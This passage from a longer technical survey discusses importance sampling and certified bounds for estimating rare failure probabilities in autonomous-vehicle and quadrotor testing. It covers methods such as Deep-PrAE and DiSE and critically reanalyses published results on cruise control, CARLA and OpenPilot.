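The tester needs so many clean runs outside F because a black box could fail anywhere. A tester who knows something about where failures can lie needs far fewer. In the gap example, suppose a smaller gap is always more dangerous. Then one safe run at a gap of 0.002 shows that every larger gap is safe too. Ten more runs, each at the midpoint of the range still in doubt, locate the edge of the failure region to within 0.000002, so P is at most about 0.001002. These eleven runs give a tighter upper bound on P than a million weighted runs, and the bound doesn't depend on chance.

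The certificate depends on the assumption. With the extra pocket of failures just above 0.5, P is 0.0015, which makes the certificate false. None of the eleven runs goes near the pocket, so the results don't reveal the error.

Two methods use knowledge of the system in harder problems. Deep-PrAE assumes that danger increases in a known direction for each of many variables. DiSE analyses a program's source code to prove some of its inputs safe, then samples the rest.

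### An estimate that looks precise and is half the truth

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) present Deep-PrAE, a method designed to prevent underestimates that testers cannot detect from the test results. Their example has one input X, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a system that fails when X is far from zero in either direction. Suppose the system fails above 4 and below −4, so the failure probability P is 6.3×10⁻⁵. Suppose also that the search finds only the upper region, and the tester draws every run from a normal distribution centred at 4.

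After 10,000 runs the estimate is about 3.2×10⁻⁵, half the true value, with a measured standard error of only 2%. Each draw has a chance of about 6×10⁻¹⁶ of landing below −4, where its weight would be at least 26 billion. These draws keep the estimate unbiased in theory and make its true standard error about 330,000 times P, but no tester will ever see one. If the missed region started at −3 instead, P would be 0.0014 and the estimate would be 44 times too low, with the same measured standard error.

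Arief and colleagues proved that this gets worse as failures become rarer. The true relative error grows exponentially as the two regions move outwards, while the estimate settles on the probability of the region the search found.

A defensive mixture would keep the certificate valid here, but with α = 0.5 and 10,000 runs, the range term alone would be 0.0017, which is 27 times P.

### Dominating points

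Moving the proposal to the right places helps because it limits the weights of the failures. If the nominal distribution is a standard normal in several variables and the proposal is the same distribution centred at a point a, the weight at x is

w(x) = exp(−|a|²/2) × exp(−a·(x − a)).

The plane through a, at right angles to the line from the centre to a, divides the space in two. For every x on the far side, a·(x − a) is positive, so the weight is below exp(−|a|²/2). A failure point a is a dominating point for the failures beyond its plane, and it is more likely than any of them. In the example, 4 is the dominating point of the upper region, and no failure there has a weight above 0.00034. The lower region is on the same side of that plane as the centre, so it needs its own dominating point at −4.

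A proposal that draws half its runs around −4 and half around 4 gives every failure a weight of at most 0.00067. A tester who knows that nothing fails between −4 and 4 can use this limit in place of W_max in the empirical Bernstein bound. After 10,000 runs, the bound is about 6.8×10⁻⁵, which is 7% above P. Counting failures in 10,000 plain runs would give a bound of 3×10⁻⁴ at best.

Huang, Lam and Zhao (2018), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information*, had tried a simpler version for a convex failure set, which has a single dominating point. They spread a first batch of runs evenly over the input space and centred the proposal on the most likely failure they found. If that centre is a distance d from the true dominating point, their bound on the mean of Z² is multiplied by e^(d²), which is about 2.7 for d = 1 and 8,100 for d = 3. On a disc-shaped failure region, the method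 needed roughly half as many runs as uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

### Enclosing every failure

Deep-PrAE allows any number of dominating points. It constructs a set larger than the failure region that is certain to contain every failure, provided that the failure set is orthogonally monotone. This means that, when each variable is oriented so that larger values are more dangerous, increasing any variable never turns a failing run into a safe one.

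The method starts with a batch of labelled runs from any search that reaches the failures, such as the cross-entropy method. Each safe run implies that a whole box of inputs is safe. For example, if the car behind stays safe at 20 m/s when the leader brakes at 6 m/s², it is also safe at any lower speed with any gentler braking. The union of these boxes is the orthogonally monotone hull, and the method treats everything outside it as a possible failure.

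The hull's boundary is a staircase with many dominating points, most of which correspond to nothing in the real failure set. In a two-variable example, the staircase had 64 dominating points and the true failure set had two. Instead of sampling directly from outside the hull, Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to separate the safe runs from the failures, then adjust its decision threshold until the region it labels safe lies entirely inside the hull. This boundary is smoother, and the region beyond it still contains every failure.

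The network uses ReLU units, which output either zero or a linear function of their inputs, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces. An optimisation program can therefore find the most likely point in the enclosing set. The program then discards everything beyond the plane through that point, searches what remains, and repeats until none of the set is left. The points it finds are the dominating points of the enclosing set.

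Finally, the tester draws samples from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point, and averages their weights, counting the weight as zero for any sample outside the enclosing set. The tester uses the classifier to check whether each sample is in the set, so this stage needs no simulator runs. The average estimates the probability of the enclosing set, which is at least P.

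### The relaxed efficiency certificate

Researchers on rare events usually call an estimator efficient if it can estimate the failure probability P to within a relative error ε, with probability at least 1−δ, using a number of samples that grows no faster than some power of ln(1/P). When P falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, ln(1/P) doubles. If the power is 2, the number of samples rises fourfold, whereas plain sampling would need a million times as many as before.

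The relaxed efficiency certificate of Arief and colleagues drops the upper bound from this requirement, so the estimate may be too high by any amount but must be at least (1−ε)P with probability at least 1−δ. They proved that Deep-PrAE achieves this if the failure set is orthogonally monotone and the enclosing set meets some technical conditions.

This is weaker than a confidence bound, because the theorem describes only how the number of samples grows and gives no constants. A tester who has drawn 20,000 samples can't use it to calculate δ. The dominating points could be used to get a confidence bound. If there are m of them and the nominal distribution is standard normal, no sample in the enclosing set has a weight above m × exp(−|a|²/2), where a is the dominating point nearest the centre. The tester could use that limit in the empirical Bernstein bound or a betting bound. Samples in the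 last stage take little compute, so the tester could draw enough of them to make the margin very small.

### What Deep-PrAE achieved in tests

In one case of the two-variable example, P was 4.1×10⁻²⁴, far too small for any method without assumptions. With 30,000 samples in total, the cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of the two dominating points, and its estimates were about 50% too low, although its measured relative error was mostly under 5%. Multilevel splitting was 30–40% too low. Deep-PrAE took its first 10,000 samples from the faulty cross-entropy run and still produced a valid upper bound. Bounds from directly sampling the region outside the staircase were up to 100 times looser. Cross-entropy with two Gaussians was accurate, but a tester would have to know that two were enough.

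The longer version of the work, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems*, adds a five-variable problem in which the system fails everywhere outside a ball. Every point on the ball's surface is equally likely, so there are infinitely many dominating points. The failure probability P was 1.2×10⁻⁸, and cross-entropy underestimated it even with 75 Gaussians. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds with between 49 and 153 dominating points, depending on the network's size. In a ten-step random walk, its bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability. Their relative error was below 5% after 30,000 samples, compared with 15% for plain sampling after a million.

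The driving test is closer to adaptive cruise control. An automated car follows a human-driven car for 60 seconds using the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets acceleration from the car's speed, the gap and the closing speed. The lead car's throttle changes at random every four seconds, which gives 15 random variables. In the hardest setting, the follower can brake at no more than 2 m/s². A run fails if the gap becomes negative.

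With a budget of 10,000 samples, plain sampling produced no crashes. Deep-PrAE gave an upper bound on the crash probability, and a lower bound from a similar construction inside the failure set. In the hardest setting, it used 42 dominating points while the staircase used 5,644, and its relative error was about a third of the staircase's. Arief and colleagues estimate that checking whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 simulation runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

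These results are weaker evidence than the others because nobody knows the true crash probability. The evidence for monotonicity is also thin. The researchers plotted crashes for pairs of the first five throttle actions, with the other actions fixed, which covers at most 10 of the 105 possible pairs. They later describe the test only as "close to" orthogonally monotone, so their theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Monotonicity could plausibly fail because a leader that brakes harder early slows both cars, which could prevent a crash when it brakes again.

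The bound also loosens as variables are added. If the first batch is spread over the whole input space, the gap between the hull and the true failure boundary shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n runs and d variables. Halving the gap takes four times as many runs with two variables and about 33,000 times as many with 15. Arief's later slides, *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, list this looseness as a limitation and recommend the method only when an upper bound is enough.

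### Is a smaller gap always worse?

Monotonicity holds exactly in the simplest model of cruise control. If both cars brake at fixed rates from the start of the run, a larger starting gap leaves more room between them at every later moment. So does a slower follower, which covers less distance, or a faster leader, which covers more. Therefore, none of these changes can turn a safe run into a collision.

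A real controller chooses how hard to brake, and its choice can depend on the gap. Take a car approaching a stationary one at 20 m/s. The controller brakes at 8 m/s² if the gap is below 50 metres when it first reacts and at 3 m/s² otherwise, and it keeps to that choice until the car stops. Hard braking takes 25 metres and gentle braking takes 67. Ignoring reaction time, the outcomes are:

| Starting gap | Braking | Result |
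|---|---|---|
| Under 25 m | Hard | Collision |
| 25 to 50 m | Hard | Safe |
| 50 to 67 m | Gentle | Collision |
| Over 67 m | Gentle | Safe |

A safe run at 40 metres would lead Deep-PrAE to mark every larger gap as safe, including the gaps between 50 and 67 metres that end in collisions. The reported upper bound could then be too low, however many samples the tester drew in the last stage. A controller that kept re-checking the gap would avoid this problem because it would switch to hard braking in time. Without access to the code, a tester can't easily tell which kind of controller is being tested.

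### Proving part of the input space safe

Ray and Thakkar avoid this kind of assumption by analyzing the program's code. Their tool, DiSE, divides the inputs into regions along the program's own branches, such as x < 50 and x ≥ 50. For each region, DiSE uses a solver, software that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied, to try to prove that all inputs follow the same path and give the same result. If the proof succeeds, it gives the region's exact failure rate. Otherwise, DiSE can split the region again or run the program on random inputs from it.

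The remaining error has two parts:

error ≤ ε_stat + W_open

The statistical part, ε_stat, is the sum over sampled regions of each region's nominal probability times the uncertainty in its failure rate. The unresolved part, W_open, is the total probability of regions that DiSE has neither sampled nor settled by proof. At each step, DiSE takes the action with the largest predicted reduction in error relative to the resources required. It uses confidence sequences, so it can stop at any time.

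Ray and Thakkar illustrate this with a safety monitor whose input x follows a geometric distribution, in which each value is 10% less likely than the one before. The monitor always returns "safe" for inputs below 50. Larger inputs can trigger a fault, but only if they meet a condition too complicated for the solver. One solver call resolves all inputs below 50, leaving inputs with a total probability of 0.0057 unresolved. DiSE then samples only from inputs of 50 or more, which plain sampling would reach about once in 175 draws. To bring the total error below 0.001, DiSE has to estimate the fault rate in that region only to within about 17 percentage points.

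If a proof rules out failure everywhere except in a region of probability w, certifying a failure probability of at most τ at 95% confidence takes about 3w/τ clean runs in that region. For a τ of one in a billion, plain sampling needs three billion clean runs. The number falls to three million if w is one in a thousand, and to 3,000 if w is one in a million. The limit of about 3/τ runs no longer applies because the proof rules out controllers that fail outside the region.

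In the gap example, a proof that every gap above 0.002 is safe would let the tester make all 10,000 runs inside F. The binomial bound would then be 0.00102. The empirical Bernstein bound gets that low only after a million runs.

The measured savings vary widely. One benchmark measures how often a system's load reaches 5,000, which happens 0.67% of the time. DiSE needed about 520 samples to determine whether this rate was above or below a threshold, even when the two were extremely close. With plain sampling, 200,000 samples were not enough when the difference was 0.0005 or less. This benchmark is very favourable to DiSE because the condition is a single comparison, which a solver handles easily.

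A broader test used 126 programs from a software verification competition, with a budget of 2,000 samples each:

| Method | Median error | Programs with an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Proof only | 0.043 | 51 |
| DiSE | 0.0030 | 59 |

Plain sampling had the smallest median error and gave the tighter interval on 62 programs, while DiSE did better on the other 64. Ray and Thakkar explain that plain sampling already gives narrow intervals when the rate is close to zero. On another benchmark, plain sampling took less computation once the rate exceeded about 1%. A combined method is therefore worth using mainly when failures are rare and the solver can resolve most of the input space.

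### Why a driving system rarely allows such proofs

DiSE needs the source code, and its solver handles only linear arithmetic on whole numbers. The program must be deterministic, and its inputs must be independent with known distributions. The 126 programs remained from an initial set of 601. The researchers excluded 158 because they used features such as pointers or floating-point numbers, and another 147 ran out of time, mostly in loops that did not end. Driving controllers normally use floating-point numbers throughout, so the present tool could not analyse them even with the source code.

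The controller's code often isn't available. Even if it were, a proof would also have to cover the simulator, because whether two cars collide depends on the tyres, the brakes and the other driver as well as the controller.

Simple physics can sometimes replace code analysis. If the follower can't exceed 30 m/s, it travels at most 300 metres in 10 seconds. As long as the leader doesn't reverse, a run that starts with a larger gap can't end in a collision within that time, whatever the software does. If such starts made up 90% of the nominal distribution, the number of clean runs needed would fall by a factor of ten. But the candidate set often comes from a similar calculation, and in the cruise-control case that calculation used the wrong braking rate. Such a proof is valid only if its assumptions also hold in the simulator under test.

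### What each certificate asks the user to believe

| Method | Belief about the system | If the belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive mixture | None about where failures lie | Does not arise |
| Deep-PrAE | More danger in any variable never makes a failing run safe | The bound can be too low without warning |
| DiSE | The solver is sound and interprets the program correctly | The interval can exclude the true rate |

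All three methods take the nominal distribution as given. A poor search makes the defensive mixture's bound larger, and a poor classifier does the same to Deep-PrAE's. If DiSE's solver proves nothing, DiSE falls back to ordinary sampling with a somewhat wider interval. Wrongly assuming monotonicity is more dangerous because it lowers the bound. For a driving controller with several modes, a few plots seem too little evidence to justify that assumption.

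A tester who still wants to use monotonicity can check it with random runs in the region that it implies is safe. One failure there disproves the assumption. If 3,000 such runs all pass, failures in that region add at most 0.001 to P at 95% confidence, whether or not the assumption is true. The tester can then report the small bound that relies on monotonicity alongside the larger one that does not.

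## Tests on adaptive cruise control and a quadrotor

The bound for a defensive mixture needs no assumption about where failures lie, so the practical question is how many runs it needs to be useful. Dietrich and colleagues tested it in simulations of a pair of braking cars and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). A group in Delft had tried importance sampling on cruise control two decades earlier.

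### Two braking cars

The cruise-control test uses a model that Devonport and Arcak (2019), in *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification and Monte Carlo*, had described. Each car is a point with a position and a speed v. Both cars brake fully from the start of the run, and each speed changes at the rate

−a − bv²,

where a is the deceleration from the brakes and bv² the deceleration from air drag. The model has no sensor and no reaction time, and the follower never decides how hard to brake. A car that starts at speed v stops after

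D(v) = ln(1 + bv²/a) / (2b),

which approaches the familiar v²/(2a) as drag becomes negligible. With a starting gap h, the cars avoid a collision if

h + D(v_leader) − D(v_follower) ≥ 0.

Dietrich and colleagues used this formula with a = 8 m/s² to define the candidate set and made every start in it equally likely. They then simulated cars that brake at only 3 m/s², with a random term drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2. A run failed if the cars collided within 10 seconds.

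For example, a follower at 30 m/s might start 40 metres behind a leader at 20 m/s. Without drag or the random element, if both cars brake at 8 m/s², the leader stops after 25 metres and the follower after 56.25. They end up 8.75 metres apart, so this start belongs to the candidate set. If both brake at 3 m/s², the stopping distances are 66.7 and 150 metres, and the initial gap is 43 metres too short. Since both cars slow at the same rate, the follower keeps closing at 10 m/s and hits the leader after 4 seconds.

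With faster cars, the time limit can end the test before a collision happens. A follower travelling at 36 m/s takes 12 seconds to stop when braking at 3 m/s². If it starts 145 metres behind a leader travelling at 20 m/s, it hits the leader after 10.3 seconds, at about 5 m/s, when the leader has already stopped. The test records a pass because it ends before the collision.

### A thin strip of failures

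The failures lay in a thin region along the edge of the candidate set, where the gap is barely long enough for strong brakes. Because the nominal distribution is uniform, P is the share of the candidate set's volume that fails, apart from the effect of the random element. Dietrich and colleagues estimated P at 0.00845 from 100 million plain runs. About 845,000 of those runs failed, so the standard error of the estimate is about 0.1% of P.

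How thin the strip is depends heavily on drag. For the same two speeds, 30 and 20 m/s, the formula gives:

| Drag coefficient b (per metre) | Gap needed at 8 m/s² | Gap needed at 3 m/s² | Width of the failing strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 m | 83.3 m | 52 m |
| 0.0003, roughly an ordinary car | 30.5 m | 78.3 m | 48 m |
| 0.1 | 3.57 m | 3.86 m | 0.29 m |

Strong drag provides most of the deceleration at high speed, so weaker brakes make little difference. In their demonstration, Devonport and Arcak set b to 1 and a to 4.9, with leader speeds of up to 5. At the top speed, drag slows the car five times as much as the brakes do. These values are reasonable for testing an algorithm against a known answer, but they do not model a real car. The strip's share of the volume also depends on how far the candidate set extends towards long gaps, where nothing fails. The figure of 0.845% is therefore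 specific to this benchmark and would change with a different range of gaps or speeds.

This example is useful mainly because its answer is known. Putting a = 3 into the stopping-distance formula gives the failing region almost exactly, except for the random element and the time limit. Dietrich and colleagues could therefore check both the search and the bound against something close to the truth, which is impossible for a real black box.

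### The measured slopes and what the formulas predict

Dietrich and colleagues compared the weighted bound with the binomial bound from plain sampling. On a log-log plot, the weighted bound approached the true failure probability with a slope close to −1, while the binomial bound had a slope near −0.5 and much more scatter. Changing α made hardly any difference. They attribute this to the uniform nominal distribution and the small volume of the failure-prone set F.

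Their text does not state β or the numbers of runs for this comparison, so checking it against the theory requires assumed values. With α = 0.5, β = 0.05 and a perfect surrogate, the typical margins above 0.00845 are:

| Runs | Margin by counting | Margin by weighted bound | Slope of weighted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0179 | −0.98 |
| 15,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | −0.93 |
| 100,000 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | −0.85 |
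| 570,000 | 0.00020 | 0.00006 | −0.75 |
| 10 million | 0.00005 | 0.000009 | −0.60 |

The weighted bound becomes smaller than the counting bound near 15,000 runs. At about 570,000 runs, the range term has shrunk to the size of the square-root term, and the slope is halfway between −1 and −0.5. The measured slopes agree with the theory. As in the gap example, the slope is steepest in short tests, where counting still gives the smaller bound. Most of the steepness is gone by the time the weighted margin is a fifth of the binomial margin.

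A higher α preserves the slope for longer but makes the weighted bound overtake counting later. With α = 0.9, the range term dominates until about 130 million runs, and the weighted bound overtakes counting at about 350,000. With α = 0.15, these figures fall to about 36,000 and 7,700.

This makes the reported insensitivity to α somewhat puzzling. As long as the range term dominates, the margin is proportional to 1/(1−α), so raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 should multiply the margin by 1.8, and raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 should multiply it by nine. On a log-log plot, this would move the line upwards without changing its slope. A factor of 1.8 is easy to overlook on a plot that covers several powers of ten, but a factor of nine is not. The finding probably holds for the slope, or for a modest range of α, and doesn't justify setting α close to 1.

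The test also does little to test the method on rare failures, which are its main purpose. Almost one run in a hundred fails, so 15,000 plain runs produce about 127 failures, and a point-mass simulator can finish that many runs in seconds. DNV calls the failures in this example rare and easy to miss. That is fair for a campaign of 100 runs, which has a 43% chance of producing no failures, but not for the campaigns in which the weighted bound has an advantage.

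### Other bounds on the same problem

The test compared importance sampling only with the binomial bound from plain sampling. Better bounds for the weighted runs would have made importance sampling look stronger. The next table applies the methods already described to this problem, with 10,000 runs and 95% confidence. It assumes a failure-prone set that contains every failure and is twice as large as necessary, α = 0.5 for the weighted methods, and a tenth of the runs inside F for the separate bounds.

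| Method | Typical upper bound on P |
|---|---|
| Counting under plain sampling | 0.0101 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0106 |
| Betting, full stake | 0.0091 |
| Separate bounds inside and outside F | 0.0094 |

The empirical Bernstein bound is the only one of the three targeted methods that gives a looser bound than counting here. Its range term adds 0.0017, although the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.00014. The same search and number of simulator runs would therefore have supported a lower certificate. None of these figures includes the runs spent on the search. Those runs are negligible in a campaign of a million, but in a campaign of a thousand they could change which method gives the tighter bound.

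### The quadrotor

The second system is a quadrotor with twelve variables and a simple feedback controller that reacts to the error and its rate of change. The quadrotor must rise to at least 0.92 metres within the first second, stay above that height until the run ends at 5 seconds, and never exceed 1.5 metres. Random disturbances act on its roll, pitch and yaw rates. For the candidate set, Dietrich and colleagues took a box of initial states verified in earlier work and widened it slightly so that the angles and their rates would not all start at zero.

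The test used a million runs, with α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, for a confidence of 99.9999%. The weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143. The reference value for P was about 0.0137.

The binomial figure of 0.0143 is easy to reproduce. A million plain runs with P = 0.0137 produce about 13,700 failures, for which the exact formula gives 0.01426.

The weighted figure is slightly lower than expected. With W_max = 1/0.85 = 1.18 and ln(2/β) = 14.5, the range term is

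7 × 1.18 × 14.5 / (3 × 1,000,000) = 0.00004.

The square-root term depends on the sample variance, which is about 0.00097 even with a perfect surrogate and adds 0.00017 to the bound. If the weighted estimate equals the reference value, the bound should be at least 0.0139. An estimate two standard errors low would explain a bound of 0.0138, and rounding narrows the gap further. But the surrogate was not perfect, since F missed some failures, which should have raised the bound.

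The effect of missed failures can be calculated for a surrogate that matches all the other failures exactly. With P, N and β as in the test, the typical weighted bounds are:

| α | No failures missed | 10% missed | Half missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0139 | 0.0140 | 0.0142 |
| 0.5 | 0.0138 | 0.0141 | 0.0144 |
| 0.9 | 0.0141 | 0.0147 | 0.0155 |

With α = 0.15, the weighted bound stays below the binomial 0.0143 until the surrogate misses more than half of the failures, but with α = 0.9, missing a tenth of them eliminates the advantage. This supports the cautious choice of α by Dietrich and colleagues, who argue that a large α is especially risky in high dimensions.

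The gain is modest. Counting would need about seven million runs to reach a bound of 1.39%, so the weighted bound reduces the number of runs by a factor of seven at best. But few certification decisions would depend on the difference between 1.39% and 1.43%. A tester who needed only to show that P is below 2% could do so with far fewer runs by either method.

A different version of the paper reports another quadrotor test, with α = 0.1 and only 1,000 runs. The bounds are 0.1132 and 0.1166, and the reference value for the failure probability is 0.0975. The nominal distribution in that version is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, truncated to within 0.4 or less of the centre in every variable. Over that range the density falls by at most 8% in each variable, so the distribution is nearly uniform, and the failure probability is about the same as the share of the candidate set that F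 covers, which is almost 10%.

These two bounds don't agree with the formulas. After 1,000 runs with a typical number of failures, the binomial bound at β = 10⁻⁶ is about 0.149. The weighted bound is at least 0.170, including 0.038 from the range term, so counting failures should have given a clearly tighter bound. With 10,000 runs, both formulas would give about 0.112, which is much closer to the printed values, so the number of runs may be a misprint. Either way, this version is weak evidence that weighting helps, because failures are so common that plain sampling finds plenty of them.

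### The Delft tests of 2005 to 2007

The Dutch tests used a controller that reacts to the car ahead. In *A probabilistic approach for validation of advanced driver assistance systems* (Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen, 2005), both cars start at 30 m/s with a gap of 40 metres, and the follower sets its acceleration to

1.7 × (leader's speed − own speed) + 1.2 × (gap − 40),

within limits of ±2.5 m/s². Only the leader's acceleration varies. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 m/s², a rough description of measurements from field tests.

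A follower braking at its limit needs 180 metres to stop. A leader braking at rate d needs 450/d metres, so a collision is unavoidable when 40 + 450/d is less than 180, that is, when d exceeds 3.2 m/s². The simulated boundary was slightly lower, at 3.015 m/s², because the controller brakes only once the gap has begun to close. The leader braked harder than this in about 2.2% of runs. Gietelink and colleagues counted these as cases where the driver would have to intervene. They considered a rate of around 5% reasonable for cruise control, which they describe as a comfort system rather than a collision-avoidance system.

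The first proposal distribution in *Probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems* (Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen, 2005) was a straight line, highest at the hardest braking and falling to zero at the strongest acceleration. It cut the variance by a factor of only 3.5, even though about 58% of its draws end in a collision. It puts 44% of its draws at braking harder than 5 m/s², which happens about four times in 10,000 under the nominal distribution. Most real failures lie just beyond the failure boundary, so many of the extra collisions added little information.

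The 2006 study by Gietelink and colleagues replaced the line with a kernel density estimate and counted a time to collision below 6 seconds, instead of a collision, as the failure, so P rose to 0.0363. The aim was an estimate no more than 0.01 too low, with 99% confidence. The Chernoff bound, here the same as Hoeffding's inequality, requires

ln(1/0.01) / (2 × 0.01²) = 23,026 runs.

Each of the two cheaper designs began with 2,391 plain runs and used the result to decide how many more to make. Gietelink and colleagues repeated every design 10,000 times and recorded the error that only 1% of the repetitions exceeded:

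| Design | Runs per repetition | Error exceeded in 1% of repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, Chernoff bound | 23,026 | 0.0028 |
| Two stages, binomial approximation | 3,326 to 4,804 | 0.0070 |
| Two stages, importance sampling in the second | 2,519 to 2,810 | 0.0081 |

All three met the target of 0.01, which shows that the third design worked for one problem with one variable.

This doesn't make the design a general guarantee, because only the first stage uses an exact inequality. Gietelink and colleagues calculated the length of the second stage with a normal approximation to the binomial distribution, which is least reliable for rare failures. They then shortened that stage by a ratio of variances predicted from the first-stage runs, before drawing any weighted runs. If the first stage misses a small region of failures, the predicted variance is too low and the second stage too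 short. No inequality in the method covers this error, whereas the range term in the bound of Dietrich and colleagues does. The target error of 0.01 is also too large for rare events. It is more than a quarter of P in this example, and would be ten times P if one run in a thousand failed.

*Design and Validation of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Gietelink, 2007) repeats the example with a different starting gap (66 metres) and braking limit (3 m/s²), but reports the same P and the same numbers of runs. Different settings are unlikely to give identical results, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. The comparison between the designs doesn't depend on which is wrong, since each had to estimate the same probability.

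The thesis also tested a harder case with four variables: the gap, both speeds and the leader's acceleration. The true collision probability was 0.112. A regular grid of 384 starts estimated it at only 0.045, but showed roughly where the collisions were. Three rounds of importance sampling, with 384 runs each, brought the combined estimate to 0.111.

Gietelink reports a 15-fold reduction here, from the 23,026 runs that the conservative Chernoff bound requires to the 1,536 actually made. Importance sampling brought the estimate within 0.01 of the true value after 332 runs and plain sampling after 1,015, a reduction of only about a factor of three. This comparison uses a single sequence of runs for each method, because 10,000 repetitions would have taken too long. After 1,015 plain runs the standard error is still about 0.01, so when the estimate settled was partly luck.

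## Importance sampling on complete driving systems

The Delft tests varied at most four quantities, and each kept its value for the whole run. A complete driving system also has to cope with other drivers who change speed or lane, and with sensor errors that change from moment to moment. If the simulator draws a new disturbance every tenth of a second, a 10-second run contains 100 of them.

### How the weights grow

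Let x_t be the disturbance at step t, such as the error in the measured distance to the car ahead, and let s_t be the state of the simulation at that step. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, give the weight of a run of T steps as

w = ∏_{t=1}^{T} μ_n(x_t | s_t) / μ_p(x_t | s_t).

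The controller's reactions and the physics follow the same rules under both distributions, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio. The tester needs only the densities of the disturbances, so the controller can stay a black box.

Small differences between the nominal and proposal densities compound over a run. If the nominal density is 1.1 times the proposal density at each of 100 steps, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 14,000. If the ratio is inverted, the weight is about 1/14,000. Two runs whose ratios stay within about 10% of 1 at every step can therefore differ in weight by a factor of 190 million. For Gaussian noise, a proposal that shifts the mean by 0.3 standard deviations at every step has a mean squared weight of e^(0.09T) after T steps, which is 8,100 after 100 steps and 66 million after 200. The estimate is precise only if the failing runs do not have the large weights.

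Using a defensive mixture at every step does not solve this. With α = 0.5, no single ratio exceeds 2, but the weight of a 100-step run is the product of its ratios and can reach 2^100, or about 10³⁰. With α = 0.15, it can still reach 11 million. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) point out this difference between limiting one ratio and limiting the weight of a run in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*.

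Their own experiment shows how inaccurate the product can be. A car follows another for 100 steps in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and brakes only when its camera system detects the car ahead. A small neural network imitates the errors of a detector trained on real traffic images, which misses the other car in at most about 2% of steps at safe distances. A run fails if the gap falls below 2 metres. None of 10,000 plain runs failed.

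Innes and Ramamoorthy compared two proposals. One made the detector miss the car half the time at every step. The other, a neural network, learned to lower the detection rate only when the cars were close:

| Proposal | Test runs | Share of runs that failed | Estimate of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half missed at every step | 100 | 77% | 2.6×10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Half missed at every step | 1,000 | 75% | 4.8×10⁻⁴⁴ |
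| Depends on distance | 100 | 52% | 5.0×10⁻¹⁵ |

With the first proposal, most misses happened while the cars were far apart and contributed nothing to a crash. If the real detector misses 1% of the time, each needless miss multiplies the weight by 0.01/0.5, or 1/50, and a run contains dozens of them. All three estimates are unbiased, but the first is about 33 orders of magnitude below the last, and its reported standard error is only 18% of its value. The last estimate is far more believable, but its standard error is 76% of its value, and nobody could check it by plain sampling.

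### Highway traffic and OpenPilot

The earliest of these studies, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), drew all its random values at the start of each run. It simulated six vehicles on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The random values were the starting positions, headings and speeds, along with 404 parameters of a neural network that drove the five cars other than the one being tested. The network had learned to imitate human drivers from recorded traffic. These five cars still reacted to events, but their driving style did not change during a run.

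This gives about 500 random variables, so the weight is still a product of hundreds of factors. To keep it numerically stable, O'Kelly and colleagues let the cross-entropy search move the mean of each network parameter by at most 0.01. This also kept the simulated drivers' behavior reasonably human. But the weights still had no upper limit. Near the edge of the range of starting positions, the nominal density falls in proportion to the distance from the edge, while the permitted proposal densities could fall as fast as the sixth power of that distance. The weight then grows without limit, and if simulations that start near the edge can end in failure, the variance can be infinite.

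A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. For a driving program that relied on lidar, with a threshold of 0.14 seconds, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of 2.0×10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.9×10⁻⁵. A reference of 1.3 million plain runs gave 1.2×10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.3×10⁻⁵. This comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) already used to search for the proposal distribution. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 0.5×10⁻⁵, so importance sampling was less precise on this problem for the same total number of runs.

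The method did better with a camera-based program, for which simulation was about 15 times slower. The settings tuned on the lidar program also worked for this one, so the search took only 20,000 runs. With a threshold of 0.22 seconds, 50,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of 5.9×10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 1.8×10⁻⁵. Plain sampling would have needed about 2.5 times as many runs in total for the same precision.

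Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied the same approach to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI that had by then driven more than 10 million miles on the road. They ran it in CARLA on a highway with five other cars, varying the weather as well as the starting positions, speeds and driving styles. A run lasted at most 10 seconds and failed if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

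Norden and colleagues searched for failures with multilevel splitting, then trained a normalizing flow on the failures they found and used the flow as a proposal. For dangerous events, the weighted estimate had about a hundredth of the variance of plain sampling, even when plain sampling was given as many runs as the search and the test together. For events more common than about one in a thousand, plain sampling was more efficient than splitting.

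About one run in 10,000 failed. Each run lasted 10 seconds at 20 m/s, so this is one failure in roughly 1,250 miles. At this rate, the reference set of about 160,000 plain runs would contain about 16 failures. For 16 failures, the binomial upper bound on the failure rate, which requires no assumption about the splitting or the flow, is 1.5×10⁻⁴ per run at 95% confidence, or one failure in about 820 miles.

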